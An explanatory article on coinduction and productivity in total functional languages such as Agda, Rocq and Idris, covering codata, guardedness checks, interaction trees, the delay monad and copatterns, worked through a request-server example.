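# Coinduction and productivity: checking programs that must run forever

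## Termination, productivity and infinite data

A program whose output never ends is productive if each finite part of that output takes only finitely many steps to compute. Coinduction is the method of proof used for such programs. Both ideas come from the theory of programming languages, and they matter most in total languages, whose compilers accept a program only if they can show that its evaluation never gets stuck or hangs. Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Idris each contain a total language. Mathematicians use these systems to check proofs, and programmers use them to write software and prove that it works.

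Total languages guarantee that programs won't hang, but they still allow programs that should run until somebody switches them off, such as servers, flight controllers and operating systems. They require these programs to be productive instead of requiring them to terminate, as other programs must.

### Why total languages forbid hanging

A type describes the values an expression can have, such as integers for `Int` or true and false for `Bool`. In most functional languages, however, an expression may fail to produce a value of its type. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) points out that evaluating an expression of type `Int` may yield an integer, run forever or stop with an error. David Turner, who designed the language Miranda, wanted to rule out the last two outcomes.

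The shortest program that needs a termination check is `loop = loop`. To type-check this definition, a compiler assumes that `loop` has some type A and tests whether the right-hand side also has type A. It does, because the right-hand side is `loop` again. This works for any A, so `loop` has every type.

In Haskell, `loop` only makes a program hang. In a proof assistant, types are also statements, and a program of a given type counts as a proof of that statement. A type with no values, which Rocq calls `False`, is a statement with no proof. If the compiler accepted `loop`, it would also have type `False`, and every other statement follows from a proof of `False`. *ImpCEvalFun*, a chapter of the textbook series *Software Foundations*, gives the Rocq version, a one-line function that calls itself and has result type `False`, which Rocq rejects. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions*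 compares such a definition to arguing that a proposition is true because it is true.

Arithmetic breaks down in the same way. *Total functional programming* (Seo, 2015) repeats an example from Turner's later work, `loop n = 1 + loop n`. When n = 0, this becomes `loop 0 = 1 + loop 0`. Subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by any number k gives 0 = k, so all numbers are equal. The subtraction is invalid because e − e = 0 holds for numbers, and `loop 0` is not a number, although its type is `Int`. Theorists write ⊥ ("bottom") for the missing value and add it to every type of an ordinary language. Turner complained that ⊥ then breaks ordinary rules of reasoning, including e − e = 0 and induction. A total language has no ⊥, so a programmer can treat the equations in the program as true.

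Gallicchio (2022) tried to carry out the subtraction argument in Lean, using a loop that adds one to a counter forever. The attempt failed because Lean would not unfold the loop's definition inside a proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, a function marked `partial` may hang when it runs, but Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, treats it as a constant whose definition cannot be unfolded and requires only that its result type have at least one value. As a result, hardly anything about the function's behaviour can be proved.

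Languages in actual use restrict recursion, but one can instead change the logic. Bobrow, Ford and Milenković (2025), in *Have a thing?*, allow any recursive definition but require a proof that a term has a value before certain rules may use it. For a hanging term that proof would be circular, so the contradiction cannot be derived. Their system so far handles only natural numbers and booleans, and they leave infinite types to future work.

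### Turner's data and codata

Turner's restriction for finite values is easy to state: a recursive call must apply to a part of the argument. The sum of a list obeys it, since `sum (x :: xs) = x + sum xs` calls itself on the rest of the list, and a finite list runs out. (The symbol `::` puts one element in front of a list; an operation that builds values of a type in this way is a constructor.)

Turner then put the obvious objection himself: "If all programs terminate, how do we write an operating system?" His answer treats an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. Each response can be the work of a finite computation even though the stream has no end. He therefore divided types into data, whose values are finite, and codata, whose values may be infinite. Turner (2004), in *Total Functional Programming*, kept the same division. A type of endless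 streams looks like this:

```
codata Stream a = a :: Stream a
```

A stream consists of one element, its head, and another stream, its tail. The definition has no case for an empty stream, so every stream is infinite.

A rule about when to stop evaluating prevents an infinite value from causing an infinite computation. Turner counts an expression as fully evaluated once it begins with a constructor of a codata type. `0 :: rest` is therefore fully evaluated whatever `rest` is, and `rest` is evaluated only when another part of the program takes the tail.

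The separation matters because some functions work on finite lists but not on endless ones. The blog post *Data and Codata* compares the sum of a list with a running total. Summing an endless list never finishes, but a running total produces a new figure after each item. Starting from 0, with the input 1, 1, 1, …, it produces 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Haskell has a single list type for both, so a programmer can try to sum an endless list. With separate types, the compiler rejects the call.

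In 2007 the type theorist Conor McBride answered the operating-system objection more bluntly, in a mailing-list thread opened by *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded* (Conway, 2007). Critics had often told him that an operating system isn't meant to terminate. "No, an operating system is supposed to remain responsive," he wrote, and total programs over codata do that. Another reader asked how waiting for input fits in. McBride replied with a codata type in which every value holds a question and a function from any possible answer to the next value of the same type. A program is waiting when it has the function but not yet its argument. Once the answer comes, a finite computation leads to the next question.

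Codata also partly offsets the other drawback that Turner acknowledged, the loss of Turing completeness, which is the ability to express every computable function. Suppose a total language contained its own interpreter, `eval p x`, which runs program number p on input x. Then `evil p = 1 + eval p p` would also be a program in the language, with some number e. Running it on e gives `evil e = 1 + eval e e = 1 + evil e`, which implies 0 = 1. So no total language can contain its own interpreter as an ordinary terminating function. In a comment on the blog post *Strong functional programming* (2012), McBride observed that a total language can still simulate any Turing machine if the simulation is codata. The user can run the simulation for any finite time, and its type doesn't guarantee that it will halt.

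### What productivity means

Dijkstra (1980), in *On the productivity of recursive definitions*, asked when a finite expression can stand for an infinite sequence. His test was that the first n elements should be defined for every n from 1 upwards, which one proves by induction on n. In terms of running programs:

> A stream is productive if, for every n, evaluation reaches its first n elements after finitely many steps.

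The number of steps may depend on n and may grow without limit. *Data-Oblivious Stream Productivity* (Endrullis, Grabmayer and Hendriks, 2008) describes productivity for infinite structures as the counterpart of termination for finite ones.

```
zeros = 0 :: zeros

s = s

filter p (x :: xs) = if p x then x :: filter p xs
                            else filter p xs
```

Unfolding `zeros` once gives `0 :: zeros`, and unfolding it again gives `0 :: 0 :: zeros`. Each unfolding adds one element, so the first n elements always take n unfoldings and `zeros` is productive.

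Unfolding `s` gives `s`, so no constructor appears and the definition already fails at n = 1. This is `loop` at a stream type, and it is just as dangerous to the logic. If `s` is declared as a stream of elements of type `False`, its head is a proof of `False`. `zeros` cannot be used this way, because a definition of that form must supply an element, and `False` has none. Productivity is therefore necessary for consistency, as well as useful to people who write servers. *Sikkel* (2022), which presents a library for Agda, notes that Agda needs productivity in order to be sound as a logic.

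The third definition keeps the elements of a stream that pass a test p and drops the rest. Applied to 0, 1, 2, 3, … with the test "is even", it finds each next element after at most two tries. With the test "is less than 3", it delivers 0, 1 and 2, then examines 3, 4, 5 and so on for ever without delivering a fourth element, so the result is not productive. Watson (2021), in *Non-productive/Non-terminating code sample*, encountered this problem in Idris with a test that no number passes. The program hung even though the list and its filtered version were both marked `total`. Guillaume Allais replied that the code used Idris's finite list type as if it were codata, and that Idris should have rejected it.

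Whether a filter is productive can therefore depend on facts about the elements rather than on the shape of the code. *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes* (Gibbons, 2025) examines a program by Richard Bird that computes the primes by removing the composites from 3, 4, 5, …, and computes the composites as multiples of the primes. The program gives the first prime, 2, explicitly, because otherwise computing the first prime would require the first composite, which would require the first prime. This makes the program productive, but Gibbons's proof needs the number-theoretic theorem that the prime following p is smaller than p². No algorithm can decide productivity for every definition, and practical checks accept only some of the productive ones.

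Each element that appears must also have a value. Endrullis and colleagues give two examples that differ in one digit. In `S = 0 :: S(6) :: S`, where `S(6)` means element six of S counting from zero, every element from the third on equals the one two places before it. So S(6) = S(4) = S(2) = S(0) = 0, and S is a stream of zeros. In `T = 0 :: T(7) :: T`, the same steps lead from T(7) to T(5), T(3) and T(1). But T(1) is defined as T(7), so the second element never gets a value, even though new cells of T keep appearing.

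### Recursion beside corecursion

Corecursion defines codata by an equation that refers to itself, as in `zeros`. Corecursion and its proof methods closely mirror recursion and its proof methods.

| | Recursion, for data | Corecursion, for codata |
|---|---|---|
| Values | finite | possibly infinite |
| Direction of work | takes the argument apart | builds up the result |
| Safe self-reference | on a part of the argument | directly under a constructor of the result |
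| Guarantee | termination | productivity |
| Method of proof | induction: the property holds of the simplest values, and each constructor preserves it | coinduction: the property holds of the present step, and every next step preserves it |

The words "directly under" in the table matter because a stream can stall even when its self-reference comes after a constructor. *Foundational Extensible Corecursion* (2015) gives the example `a = 1 :: tail a`, a stream that consists of 1 followed by its own tail. Here `tail` strips the constructor off again. Unfolding `tail a` gives `tail (1 :: tail a)`, which is `tail a`, so the stream stalls after one element.

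Mathematicians describe streams as a final coalgebra. A coalgebra here is a machine with a set of states and a rule that turns each state into one output and a next state. The type of streams is final because every state of any such machine corresponds to exactly one stream, the outputs the machine gives from that state onwards.

Coinduction depends on this uniqueness. In Turner's simplest example, `x = 1 :: x` and `y = 1 :: y`, and the task is to prove that x = y. Induction doesn't apply because there is no simplest case to start from. Coinduction requires only that both heads are 1 and that the tails are again x and y. Taking tails repeatedly will then never reveal a difference, which is what equality means for codata.

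### What productivity does not promise

A productive program can still produce the wrong values, because productivity only requires that each element can be computed in finite time. For example, `zeros` is productive, but it would be the wrong program for listing the prime numbers.

Productivity also doesn't limit how long each element takes to compute. According to Idris Community material, a total function can take arbitrarily long to compute its result, and the same is true of each element of a stream. Turner's rules allow the Ackermann function, a function of two numbers known for growing very quickly. The stream of its values at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on is productive and begins 1, 3, 7, 61, but the fifth element has too many digits for any computer to store.

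Productivity does not guarantee an answer to a particular request. A server that responds "busy" to every message is productive because it always produces a response. McBride conceded in Conway's thread that "mere productivity might not be enough" where questions must eventually get answers. That requirement is a liveness property, a claim that something will eventually happen. He advised putting some finite data inside the codata, so that only finitely many "busy" responses can come before the real one.

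## Choosing a type for the program's behaviour

A productivity check guarantees that the next constructor of an infinite value arrives after finitely many steps. How useful this is depends on what the constructor represents. In a stream of replies, the next constructor holds a reply. In other types, it may hold a request for more input, or only a sign that the program is still working. The first step in writing a program that never stops is therefore to choose a type to describe its behaviour.

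Consider a server that reads a request, calls a tool such as a database search, sends a reply and starts again. Four types could describe it:

| Type | Form | What arrives next |
|---|---|---|
| Stream function | a stream of requests in, a stream of answers out | an answer |
| Step function | state and input in, new state and output out | an output and a new state |
| Command-response tree | a command and, for each possible response, the program that follows | a command |
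| Tree with silent steps | the same, plus a constructor for internal work | a command, or a sign that work continues |

### Stream functions and step functions

Turner's operating system was a stream function. Without the tool call, the server looks like this in the same style:

```
serve : Stream Request -> Stream Answer
serve (req :: reqs) = answer req :: serve reqs
```

Manning's *Streams and processes*, a chapter of an Idris textbook, treats web servers, real-time games and interactive command prompts in this way. The type is short, and stream functions are easy to combine because the output of one can be the input of the next.

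The weakness lies in timing. Nothing in the type ties the first answer to the first request:

```
pairUp (r1 :: r2 :: reqs) = answer r1 :: answer r2 :: pairUp reqs
```

`pairUp` is productive if the whole input stream is available. But if a client waits for its first answer before sending a second request, both sides wait forever, because `pairUp` needs two requests before it can produce anything. The type also doesn't include calls to the tool or results from it. These would need another pair of streams, and the programmer would have to keep all four synchronized.

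A step function removes the timing problem, because it handles one input at a time:

```
step : State -> Request -> (State, Answer)

run : State -> Stream Request -> Stream Answer
run s (req :: reqs) = let (s', ans) = step s req
                      in ans :: run s' reqs
```

`run` is the only endless part, and a library can supply it once for everyone. The programmer writes `step`, an ordinary function that must terminate. Each answer depends on the current request and the state left by earlier ones, but not on later requests. This property is called causality.

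*Interactive Programming in Agda* (Abel, Adelsberger and Setzer, 2016) uses a general function of this kind, `unfold`, to generate Collatz sequences. The step function halves an even number n, replaces an odd one with 3n + 1, and stops at 1. Starting from 6, the program outputs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and ends. Agda accepts the program without a proof of the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive starting number eventually leads to 1. Agda's check requires only that each next number can be computed in finitely many steps, which is true whether or not the sequence ends.

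Step functions become awkward when one request takes several exchanges. The state then has to record how far the conversation has got:

```
data State  = Idle | Waiting Request
data Input  = NewRequest Request | ToolResult Result
data Output = CallTool Query | Send Answer

step Idle          (NewRequest req) = (Waiting req, CallTool (query req))
step (Waiting req) (ToolResult res) = (Idle, Send (answer req res))
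```

A total language rejects this definition because it doesn't cover a tool result that arrives while the server is idle or a new request that arrives while the server is waiting. The programmer has to invent behaviour for both cases, even if neither can happen. A server that makes five tool calls in a row needs five waiting states, and each one adds more impossible cases.

### The request server as a command-response tree

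A command-response tree keeps the order of the conversation in the program text. McBride's answer to the operating-system objection, in the Haskell-Cafe (2007) thread, was a very simple tree of this kind, `Punter = Speak String (String -> Punter)`. Both the questions and the answers are strings. The request server needs three commands, each with its own type of response:

```
data Command = Read | Call Query | Reply Answer

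Response : Command -> Type
Response Read      = Request
Response (Call q)  = Result
Response (Reply a) = Unit

codata Server = Do (c : Command) (Response c -> Server)
```

`Response` is a function that returns a type, which dependently typed languages such as Agda and Idris allow. Reading yields a request and calling the tool yields a result. Replying yields only an acknowledgement, the single value of the type `Unit`. With `\req -> …` for a function whose argument is `req`, the server is:

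```
serve : Server
serve = Do Read                     (\req ->
        Do (Call (query req))       (\res ->
        Do (Reply (answer req res)) (\ok  ->
        serve)))
```

Evaluating `serve` gives the command `Read` and a function. Evaluation stops there until a request arrives. Applying the function to the request gives the command `Call (query req)` and another function, which takes the tool's result. Applying that function to the result gives the `Reply` command and a third function, which takes the acknowledgement and returns `serve`.

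The impossible cases are gone, because the function that follows `Call` accepts only a tool result. Causality holds by construction, because the code after `Read` is a function of the request and can't run before the request exists. A server that collects two requests before answering either, as `pairUp` does, would need two `Read` commands in a row, which a reviewer can see in the code.

### Hancock and Setzer's interactive programs

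The general form of this type comes from Hancock and Setzer's *Interactive Programs in Dependent Type Theory*. They start from a set C of commands and, for each command c, a set R(c) of responses. A program is either a leaf, which holds a final result, or a command c with one continuation for each response in R(c). The request server has no leaves because it never finishes.

Many languages don't use such trees. In ML or Lisp, evaluating an expression can print a line or read a file directly. Hancock and Setzer (2004), in *Interactive Programs and Weakly Final Coalgebras in Dependent Type Theory*, explain why a dependently typed language can't do the same. Its type checker evaluates expressions to compare types, so checking a program could trigger its side effects, and whether the program passed might depend on what a user typed. In their approach, evaluation only determines the next command.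 A driver outside the language executes the command and passes the response back to the program.

Their first paper also states what such a program guarantees. They call an I/O program normalising if, at the start and after every response, it reaches its next command or its end in a finite amount of time. For a command-response tree, this property is productivity. It doesn't guarantee that a response will arrive. If the tool never returns a result, the server waits forever, and no check on the server's code can prevent that.

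Under this definition, a loop can run forever without reaching a constructor. Hancock and Setzer define a `repeat` loop whose body returns either a final result or a value for the next iteration. If the body keeps returning values for the next iteration without issuing a command, evaluation never reaches a constructor. They prevent this by requiring the body to have a separate type, IO⁺, for programs that begin with a command.

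The same restriction applies when a programmer implements one set of commands in terms of another. The operation `redirect` replaces every command in a tree with a small program over lower-level commands. It could turn the server's `Call` into three network commands that open a connection, send the query and receive the result. Each replacement must also begin with a command, because an empty replacement could destroy productivity. For example, a program that writes to a log forever would never reach a command if its logging command were replaced with a program that does nothing.

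In the 2004 paper, a programmer builds a tree from a set of states, a starting state, and a step function that gives each state's command and the next state for each response. Any such step function unfolds into a tree, and any tree can serve as its own state, so the two can describe the same behaviours. A tree is easier to read when a conversation has many stages, but a state made of plain data is easier to save to disk and restore after a crash, because the rest of a tree partway through a conversation is a function.

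Hancock and Setzer call a program client-side if it issues commands and receives responses, and server-side if it waits for commands and returns responses. These terms can mislead here, because the request server is client-side, since it issues `Read` to the system around it. Hancock and Setzer also show that the client-side form is more general, because every server-side type has an equivalent client-side one, but the converse doesn't always hold.

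Some interactive programs should be data rather than codata because they are meant to finish. The 2004 paper gives the example of a routine that issues several commands to write a file to disk. If its type is an ordinary data type of trees, every path through the tree is finite, so the type rules out an endless series of disk operations.

### Letting the state decide which commands are allowed

The type `Server` accepts some bad programs. One could read request after request and never reply, and another could reply twice to the same request. Hancock and Setzer's 2004 version can exclude both, because it makes the available commands depend on a state. Their interface has four parts:

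- a set S of states
- for each state s, a set C(s) of commands
- for each state s and command c, a set R(s, c) of responses
- a function n, where n(s, c, r) is the state after response r to command c in state s.

The request server needs two states, which record whether it owes somebody a reply:

```
data Phase = Idle | Owing

data Command : Phase -> Type where
  Read  : Command Idle
  Call  : Query  -> Command Owing
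  Reply : Answer -> Command Owing

next Idle  Read      req = Owing
next Owing (Call q)  res = Owing
next Owing (Reply a) ok  = Idle

codata Server (p : Phase) =
  Do (c : Command p) ((r : Response c) -> Server (next p c r))
```

The loop `serve` now has type `Server Idle`, and its body doesn't change. The phase is `Owing` after `Read` and `Idle` after `Reply`, so the compiler rejects a second `Read` or a second `Reply` as a type error. It still accepts a server that reads one request and then calls the tool forever, because `Call` leaves the phase at `Owing` and nothing limits the number of calls.

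The next state may depend on the response as well as the command. In one of Hancock and Setzer's examples, a program tries to open a network connection and may send data over it only if the response is success. Other examples are a printer that accepts jobs only while it is switched on, and windows that a program can write to only while they are open. In *A model of computation for single threaded sequential interactive programs*, Setzer sets out the versions with and without states side by side and notes that instructions to actuators and readings from sensors fit the same form. The form therefore suits controllers as well as servers.

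### Two libraries: ooAgda and ConsoleIO

Abel and colleagues built these ideas into ooAgda, a library for writing interactive and object-based programs in Agda. Its central type, slightly simplified, has two layers:

```
record IO (I : IOInterface) (A : Set) where
  coinductive
  field force : IO' I A

data IO' I A where
  do'     : (c : Command I) -> (Response I c -> IO I A) -> IO' I A
  return' : A -> IO' I A
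```

`IO'` is one node of the tree, either a command with its continuations or a final result. `IO` is a suspended program, and applying `force` to it computes its first node. The parameter `I` specifies the commands and responses, so the same type works for a text console, a graphics window or the request server.

Their first example, `cat`, reads a line, prints it and starts over. The response to the console's `getLine` command is either a line or `nothing`, which signals the end of the input. The program has to cover both cases, so its author can't forget to handle the end of the input. `cat` keeps running until it receives `nothing`.

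ooAgda also has state-dependent interfaces. The main example is a stack, whose state is the number of elements on it. The operation `pop`, which removes the top element, exists only in states of the form n + 1. Popping an empty stack is then a type error, whereas in Java it raises an exception that the programmer may or may not have caught. With further interfaces for windows, buttons and mouse events, Abel and colleagues wrote a small drawing program and a spaceship that moves when the user presses a button, and compiled both to executable programs.

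An object in ooAgda waits for a method call, then returns a result and a new object that holds the changed state. An IO object may also issue commands before it returns. IO objects are another natural type for the request server, because a method call delivers the request, the method's result is the reply, and `Call` is the only command left. But the commands inside a method form a tree that may be infinite, so a method can keep calling the tool and never return.

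The Idris version is smaller. Source code on Hackage, an archive of Haskell packages, contains a type `ConsoleIO` for programs that use a text console. With the type variables renamed, it reads:

```
data Command : Type -> Type where
  GetLine : Command String
  PutStr  : String -> Command ()

data ConsoleIO : Type -> Type where
  Quit : result -> ConsoleIO result
  Do   : Command resp -> (resp -> Inf (ConsoleIO result))
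                      -> ConsoleIO result
```

Each command's type includes the type of its response, so there is no separate `Response` function. For example, `GetLine : Command String` is a command whose response is a string. `Inf` marks the part of a value that may be infinite. Idris evaluates that part only on demand, and a self-reference inside it is safe.

The file uses `ConsoleIO` for an arithmetic quiz. The function `quiz` takes an endless stream of random numbers and a score. It prints the score and a multiplication question, reads the user's answer, and calls `correct` or `wrong`. Both print a message and call `quiz` again. If the user types "quit", the program ends and returns the score. Every path around the loop passes through several commands, and Idris accepts all three functions as total. The quiz also shows that the types can be used together, since a stream supplies the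 numbers for the questions and a tree describes the interaction with the user.

### Trees with silent steps

In all the trees so far, a program can do only terminating work between two commands. The request server computes `query req` after reading a request, and the compiler accepts the server only if `query` terminates for every request. This makes the server responsive but excludes some useful programs. `query` might have to search for a proof or run a user's script, and we may be unable to show in advance that this work terminates.

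Interaction trees lift the restriction. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, present them as a library for Rocq. An interaction tree has three constructors:

```
codata ITree E R = Ret R
                 | Tau (ITree E R)
                 | Vis (E A) (A -> ITree E R)
```

`Ret` ends the program with a result of type R. `Vis` issues a visible event, which acts as a command, and continues with the environment's response. The type E lists the possible events, and `E A` contains those whose response has type A. `Tau` takes a silent step, which does internal work that the outside world can't see, and then continues.

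One of their examples, `echo`, reads a number, outputs it and repeats. Another, `kill9`, reads numbers until it receives a 9 and then returns. Both would also work as command-response trees without `Tau`. The next one would not:

```
spin : ITree E R
spin = Tau spin
```

The self-reference in `spin` is directly under a constructor, so the definition passes Rocq's guardedness check. Like the stream `zeros`, `spin` is productive because each unfolding adds one constructor, but it never issues an event and never returns.

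The check has worked correctly, since `Tau` counts as a constructor. For the request server, the consequence is that Rocq would accept this:

```
serve = Vis Read (\req -> spin)
```

The server takes one request and then runs forever without issuing another command. Without `Tau`, its author would have to replace `spin`, because `hang = hang` fails the check and every value of `Server` that passes begins with a command. Adding a silent-step constructor therefore gives up the guarantee of responsiveness, and a reviewer can tell from the type alone whether that guarantee holds.

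The result type R can't distinguish a program that interacts forever from one that runs silently forever. Xia and colleagues give `echo` the result type `void`, which has no values, so `echo` can't return. But `spin`, which never interacts, has the same type.

Interaction trees include `Tau` because their main purpose is to describe programs in other languages. A C program may contain an empty endless loop, so a faithful description of C needs a tree for that loop, and `spin` is that tree. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes RISC-V instructions as interaction trees whose events read and write registers and memory. It lists similar work on LLVM's intermediate language, which many compilers use, and on a verified network server in C. Two programs that do the same job rarely take the same number of internal steps, so the library defines an equality that ignores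 finite runs of `Tau`.

The second reason is convenience. Hancock and Setzer's `repeat` had to require the loop body to begin with a command. With silent steps, a library can put a `Tau` at the start of every round and accept any body. A loop whose body does nothing then becomes `spin` instead of causing a compile-time error. This is useful for describing existing code, but risky for a new server whose author relies on the compiler to catch that mistake.

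### The delay monad and Turing-completeness

An interaction tree with no events has only `Ret` and `Tau` left. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, had already studied this type as a way to write computations that may never finish. With the constructor names that later authors use, it is:

```
codata Delay b = Now b | Later (Delay b)

never : Delay b
never = Later never
```

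A value of type `Delay b` is a computation that may produce a `b`. `Now` holds the result, and `Later` marks one more step without a result. This type is called the delay monad. A monad here is a type of computations with ways to return a value and to pass one computation's result to the next. When two delayed computations run in sequence, their `Later` steps add up.

Capretta's method starts from a function that performs one step and returns either a new intermediate value or the final result:

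```
iter : (a -> Either a b) -> a -> Delay b
iter g x = case g x of
             Left x'  -> Later (iter g x')
             Right y  -> Now y
```

`iter` calls itself only under `Later`, so it passes the guardedness check for every terminating step function `g`. An example is unbounded search, which looks for the smallest number y, starting from a given one, with f(y) = 0:

```
search : (Nat -> Nat) -> Nat -> Delay Nat
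search f y = if f y == 0 then Now y
                         else Later (search f (y + 1))
```

Let f(y) be 0 when y² is greater than 50, and 1 otherwise. Then `search f 0` tries 0 to 7 without success, since 7² is 49, and finds 8. The value of `search f 0` is eight `Later` constructors followed by `Now 8`. If f is never 0, the value is `never`.

In the standard account of computability, every partial computable function on the natural numbers can be built from a few basic functions, composition, primitive recursion and unbounded search. (A partial function may have no result for some inputs.) Total languages have all of these except unbounded search, which `iter` supplies. Capretta showed that his step-by-step method is Turing-complete, and also derived primitive recursion from it. So for any partial computable function from A to B, there is a total function from A to `Delay B` that gives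 the same results, and gives `never` where the original has no result.

`Delay` can represent a computation that may run forever without first deciding whether it halts, because no finite number of `Later` steps shows whether a `Now` will follow. Capretta explains why returning either a result or a special value ⊥ for "no result" fails in a total language. Any program can test in finite time which of the two it has received, so a total function that returned ⊥ exactly when a computation runs forever would decide whether arbitrary programs halt, which no program can do.

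McBride writes in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* that advocates of total programming are prone to a "false confession" that they gave up Turing-completeness to get their guarantees. A total function from S to T guarantees a T for every S. A programmer who can't guarantee that much can still write a total function from S to `Delay T`, or to another type of computations, which gives a weaker guarantee.

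The weaker promise also removes the earlier obstacle to an interpreter, the program `evil p = 1 + eval p p` run on its own number e. If `eval` returns a `Delay Nat`, then `evil` waits for the result of `eval p p` and adds one to it. If `evil e` eventually delivered a number v, then `eval e e`, which simulates it, would also deliver v, and `evil e` would have to deliver v + 1. So `evil e` never delivers a number, and its value is an endless series of `Later` steps. That is a valid `Delay Nat`, so there is no contradiction and the interpreter is legal.

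The logic also stays sound, because a value of type `Delay False`, such as `never`, isn't a proof of `False`. To extract a proof from it, a program would have to reach a `Now`, and `never` doesn't contain one.

McBride's own construction is closer to the request server. He treats each recursive call as a command whose response is the value of the call, so one round of a recursive definition becomes a finite command-response tree. For a Turing machine, the tree returns the state if the machine has halted, and otherwise issues a single command to get the result from the next state. The programmer then decides separately whether to answer these commands with `Delay`, a limit on the number of calls, or a proof that the recursion ends. Idris' *Data.Recursion.Free* module, partly based on McBride's paper, has functions that run such a computation for a while, or to completion if the user can prove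 it total.

A total language with `Delay` can thus express interpreters, proof searches and any other computation that may or may not finish, but the check no longer guarantees an answer. When a compiler accepts a function from `Request` to `Delay Answer`, this guarantees that the function always reaches either an answer or a `Later` after a finite amount of work. Any loop can meet that condition if its author writes `Later` in front of the recursive call. This is also true of the guarded delay type, a variant whose `Later` uses the later modality, a type former for values that become available one step from now.

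The request server can use `Delay` without giving up responsiveness, provided it limits the number of steps it is willing to wait:

```
runFor : Nat -> Delay a -> Maybe a
runFor n       (Now x)   = Just x
runFor 0       (Later d) = Nothing
runFor (n + 1) (Later d) = runFor n d
```

`runFor` terminates because its first argument shrinks at every recursive call. In the search above, it finds the answer with a limit of 8 but returns `Nothing` with a limit of 7. A server without a `Tau` constructor can call `runFor` between `Read` and `Reply`, and tell the client that the search was too long if the result is `Nothing`.

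If a fixed limit is too crude, the server can turn each `Later` into a visible command, such as `Working`, whose only response is permission to continue. McBride describes Capretta's type this way, as a computation that regularly lets its environment choose whether to interrupt it. The search may still run forever, but the system around the server now receives a command at each step and can stop the search.

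## Writing a loop that the compiler accepts

Whether a program is productive depends on how it runs, but a compiler has to decide before it runs. Rocq, Agda and Idris therefore apply a guardedness check to the program text, which requires each self-reference to appear directly under a constructor of the codata type. This guarantees productivity, and programmers can usually predict the result by applying the check by hand.

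### The check step by step

The manual of the Rocq Prover requires every recursive call to be "protected by at least one constructor, and only by constructors". In practice this takes three steps:

1. Find every self-reference on the right-hand side of the definition, including those in separate branches of an `if` or `case`.
2. Read outwards from each self-reference to the beginning of the right-hand side. There must be a constructor of the codata type on the way.
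3. Make sure that no other function on that path takes the self-reference as part of its argument.

The path to the self-reference may pass through an `if` or `case`, provided the self-reference is in a branch and not in the expression being tested. It may also pass through a function such as `\req -> …` when a constructor holds that function. Leroy's lecture on infinite data, *Sisyphus happy* (2019), treats such a constructor as having one subtree for every possible argument. This is why the request server could refer to itself inside three nested functions.

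```
from n = n :: from (n + 1)
```

`from 0` is the stream 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The compiler accepts the definition because its only self-reference, `from (n + 1)`, is directly inside the constructor `::`. The argument grows at every call, which the compiler would reject in a recursive function on data but allows in corecursion.

Leroy's next examples use natural numbers that may be infinite. Such a number is either `O`, for zero, or `S n`, for one more than n, and the definition `omega = S omega` gives infinity. Addition and subtraction look much alike:

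```
add O     q = q
add (S p) q = S (add p q)

sub O     q     = O
sub p     O     = p
sub (S p) (S q) = sub p q
```

The compiler accepts `add` because its self-reference is under `S`, and rejects `sub` because its self-reference isn't under any constructor. The rejection is justified because `sub omega omega` would remove one `S` from each side forever and never produce a constructor. Subtraction does work when one of the numbers is finite, but the check doesn't depend on which arguments a function will receive.

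The `filter` function fails for the same reason. It calls itself under `::` in the branch that keeps an element, but with no constructor around the call in the branch that drops one. Rocq reports the second call as an "unguarded recursive call". One such call is enough for Rocq to reject the definition, whatever the test `p` is.

Step 3 rules out the stalling stream `a = 1 :: tail a`. The self-reference is under a constructor, but `tail` comes between them and removes the constructor. The check doesn't examine what the function in between does, so it also rejects `nats = 0 :: map suc nats`, a productive definition of the natural numbers. CPDT, a textbook on Rocq, gives the rule in its strictest form, which requires the self-reference to be a direct argument of the constructor.

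A definition that passes is productive because every unfolding adds at least one constructor and nothing can remove it. All the other code on the right-hand side must terminate, which the compiler checks separately. Evaluation also has to stop once it has a constructor. Rocq unfolds a corecursive definition only when a `case` inspects it, so evaluating `from 0` returns the definition without unfolding it. Evaluating `hd (from 0)` gives 0, and `tl (from 0)` gives the same definition applied to 1.

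Idris applies the check according to the type. In the thread that Watson started, Guillaume Allais gave the rule as two conditions: the self-reference must be behind a constructor and under `Inf`, the marker for parts that may be infinite. He contrasted `Inf` with `Lazy`, which only postpones evaluation. A lazy list is still finite, so a function may walk to its end, and Idris accepts this one:

```
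eval []        = ()
eval (x :: xs) = eval xs
```

If the tail is marked `Inf` instead, Idris should reject the same two lines, because the list may have no end. But `as = 'a' :: as` is legal for a list with an `Inf` tail and illegal for a lazy list. A reviewer therefore has to read the type declaration before deciding whether a loop is legal.

### Defining the head, then the tail

The definition of `from` above uses constructor style, which describes how to build the stream. Copattern style describes what each observation of the stream returns:

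```
head (from n) = n
tail (from n) = from (n + 1)
```

Abel explains the name "copattern" in *Coinduction in Agda Using Copatterns and Sized Types*. Patterns on the left of an equation distinguish the forms that data can take, while copatterns distinguish the observations that a program can make of codata. The equations must cover every observation, so the definition of a stream must specify both its head and its tail.

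The guardedness check works slightly differently here, because the definition may contain no constructor. An observation on the left of the equation guards the self-reference instead. In Leroy's examples, `F x = F (S x)` fails the check and `tail (F x) = F (S x)` passes. The second equation applies only when another part of the program takes the tail, so each self-reference unfolds only after a new observation.

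In Agda the difference in style can decide whether a program compiles. Agda's *Coinduction* page defines a stream that repeats one element, first with the constructor `cons` and then with copatterns:

```
cycle a = cons a (cycle a)      -- Agda rejects this

head (cycle a) = a              -- Agda accepts this
tail (cycle a) = cycle a
```

When a programmer declares codata as a record with a head and a tail, Agda doesn't count the record's constructor as a guard. A programmer who brings a loop from Rocq or Haskell to Agda may therefore only need to rewrite it as separate equations for the head and the tail, which describe the same stream.

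The request server also has a copattern version. Suppose the observations of a server are `command`, which gives its next command, and `next`, which takes a response and gives the rest of the server:

```
command serve                       = Read
command (next serve req)            = Call (query req)
command (next (next serve req) res) = Reply (answer req res)
next (next (next serve req) res) ok = serve
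```

Each line gives the server's behaviour after a particular history of responses. The self-reference in the last line comes after three uses of `next`, so it passes.

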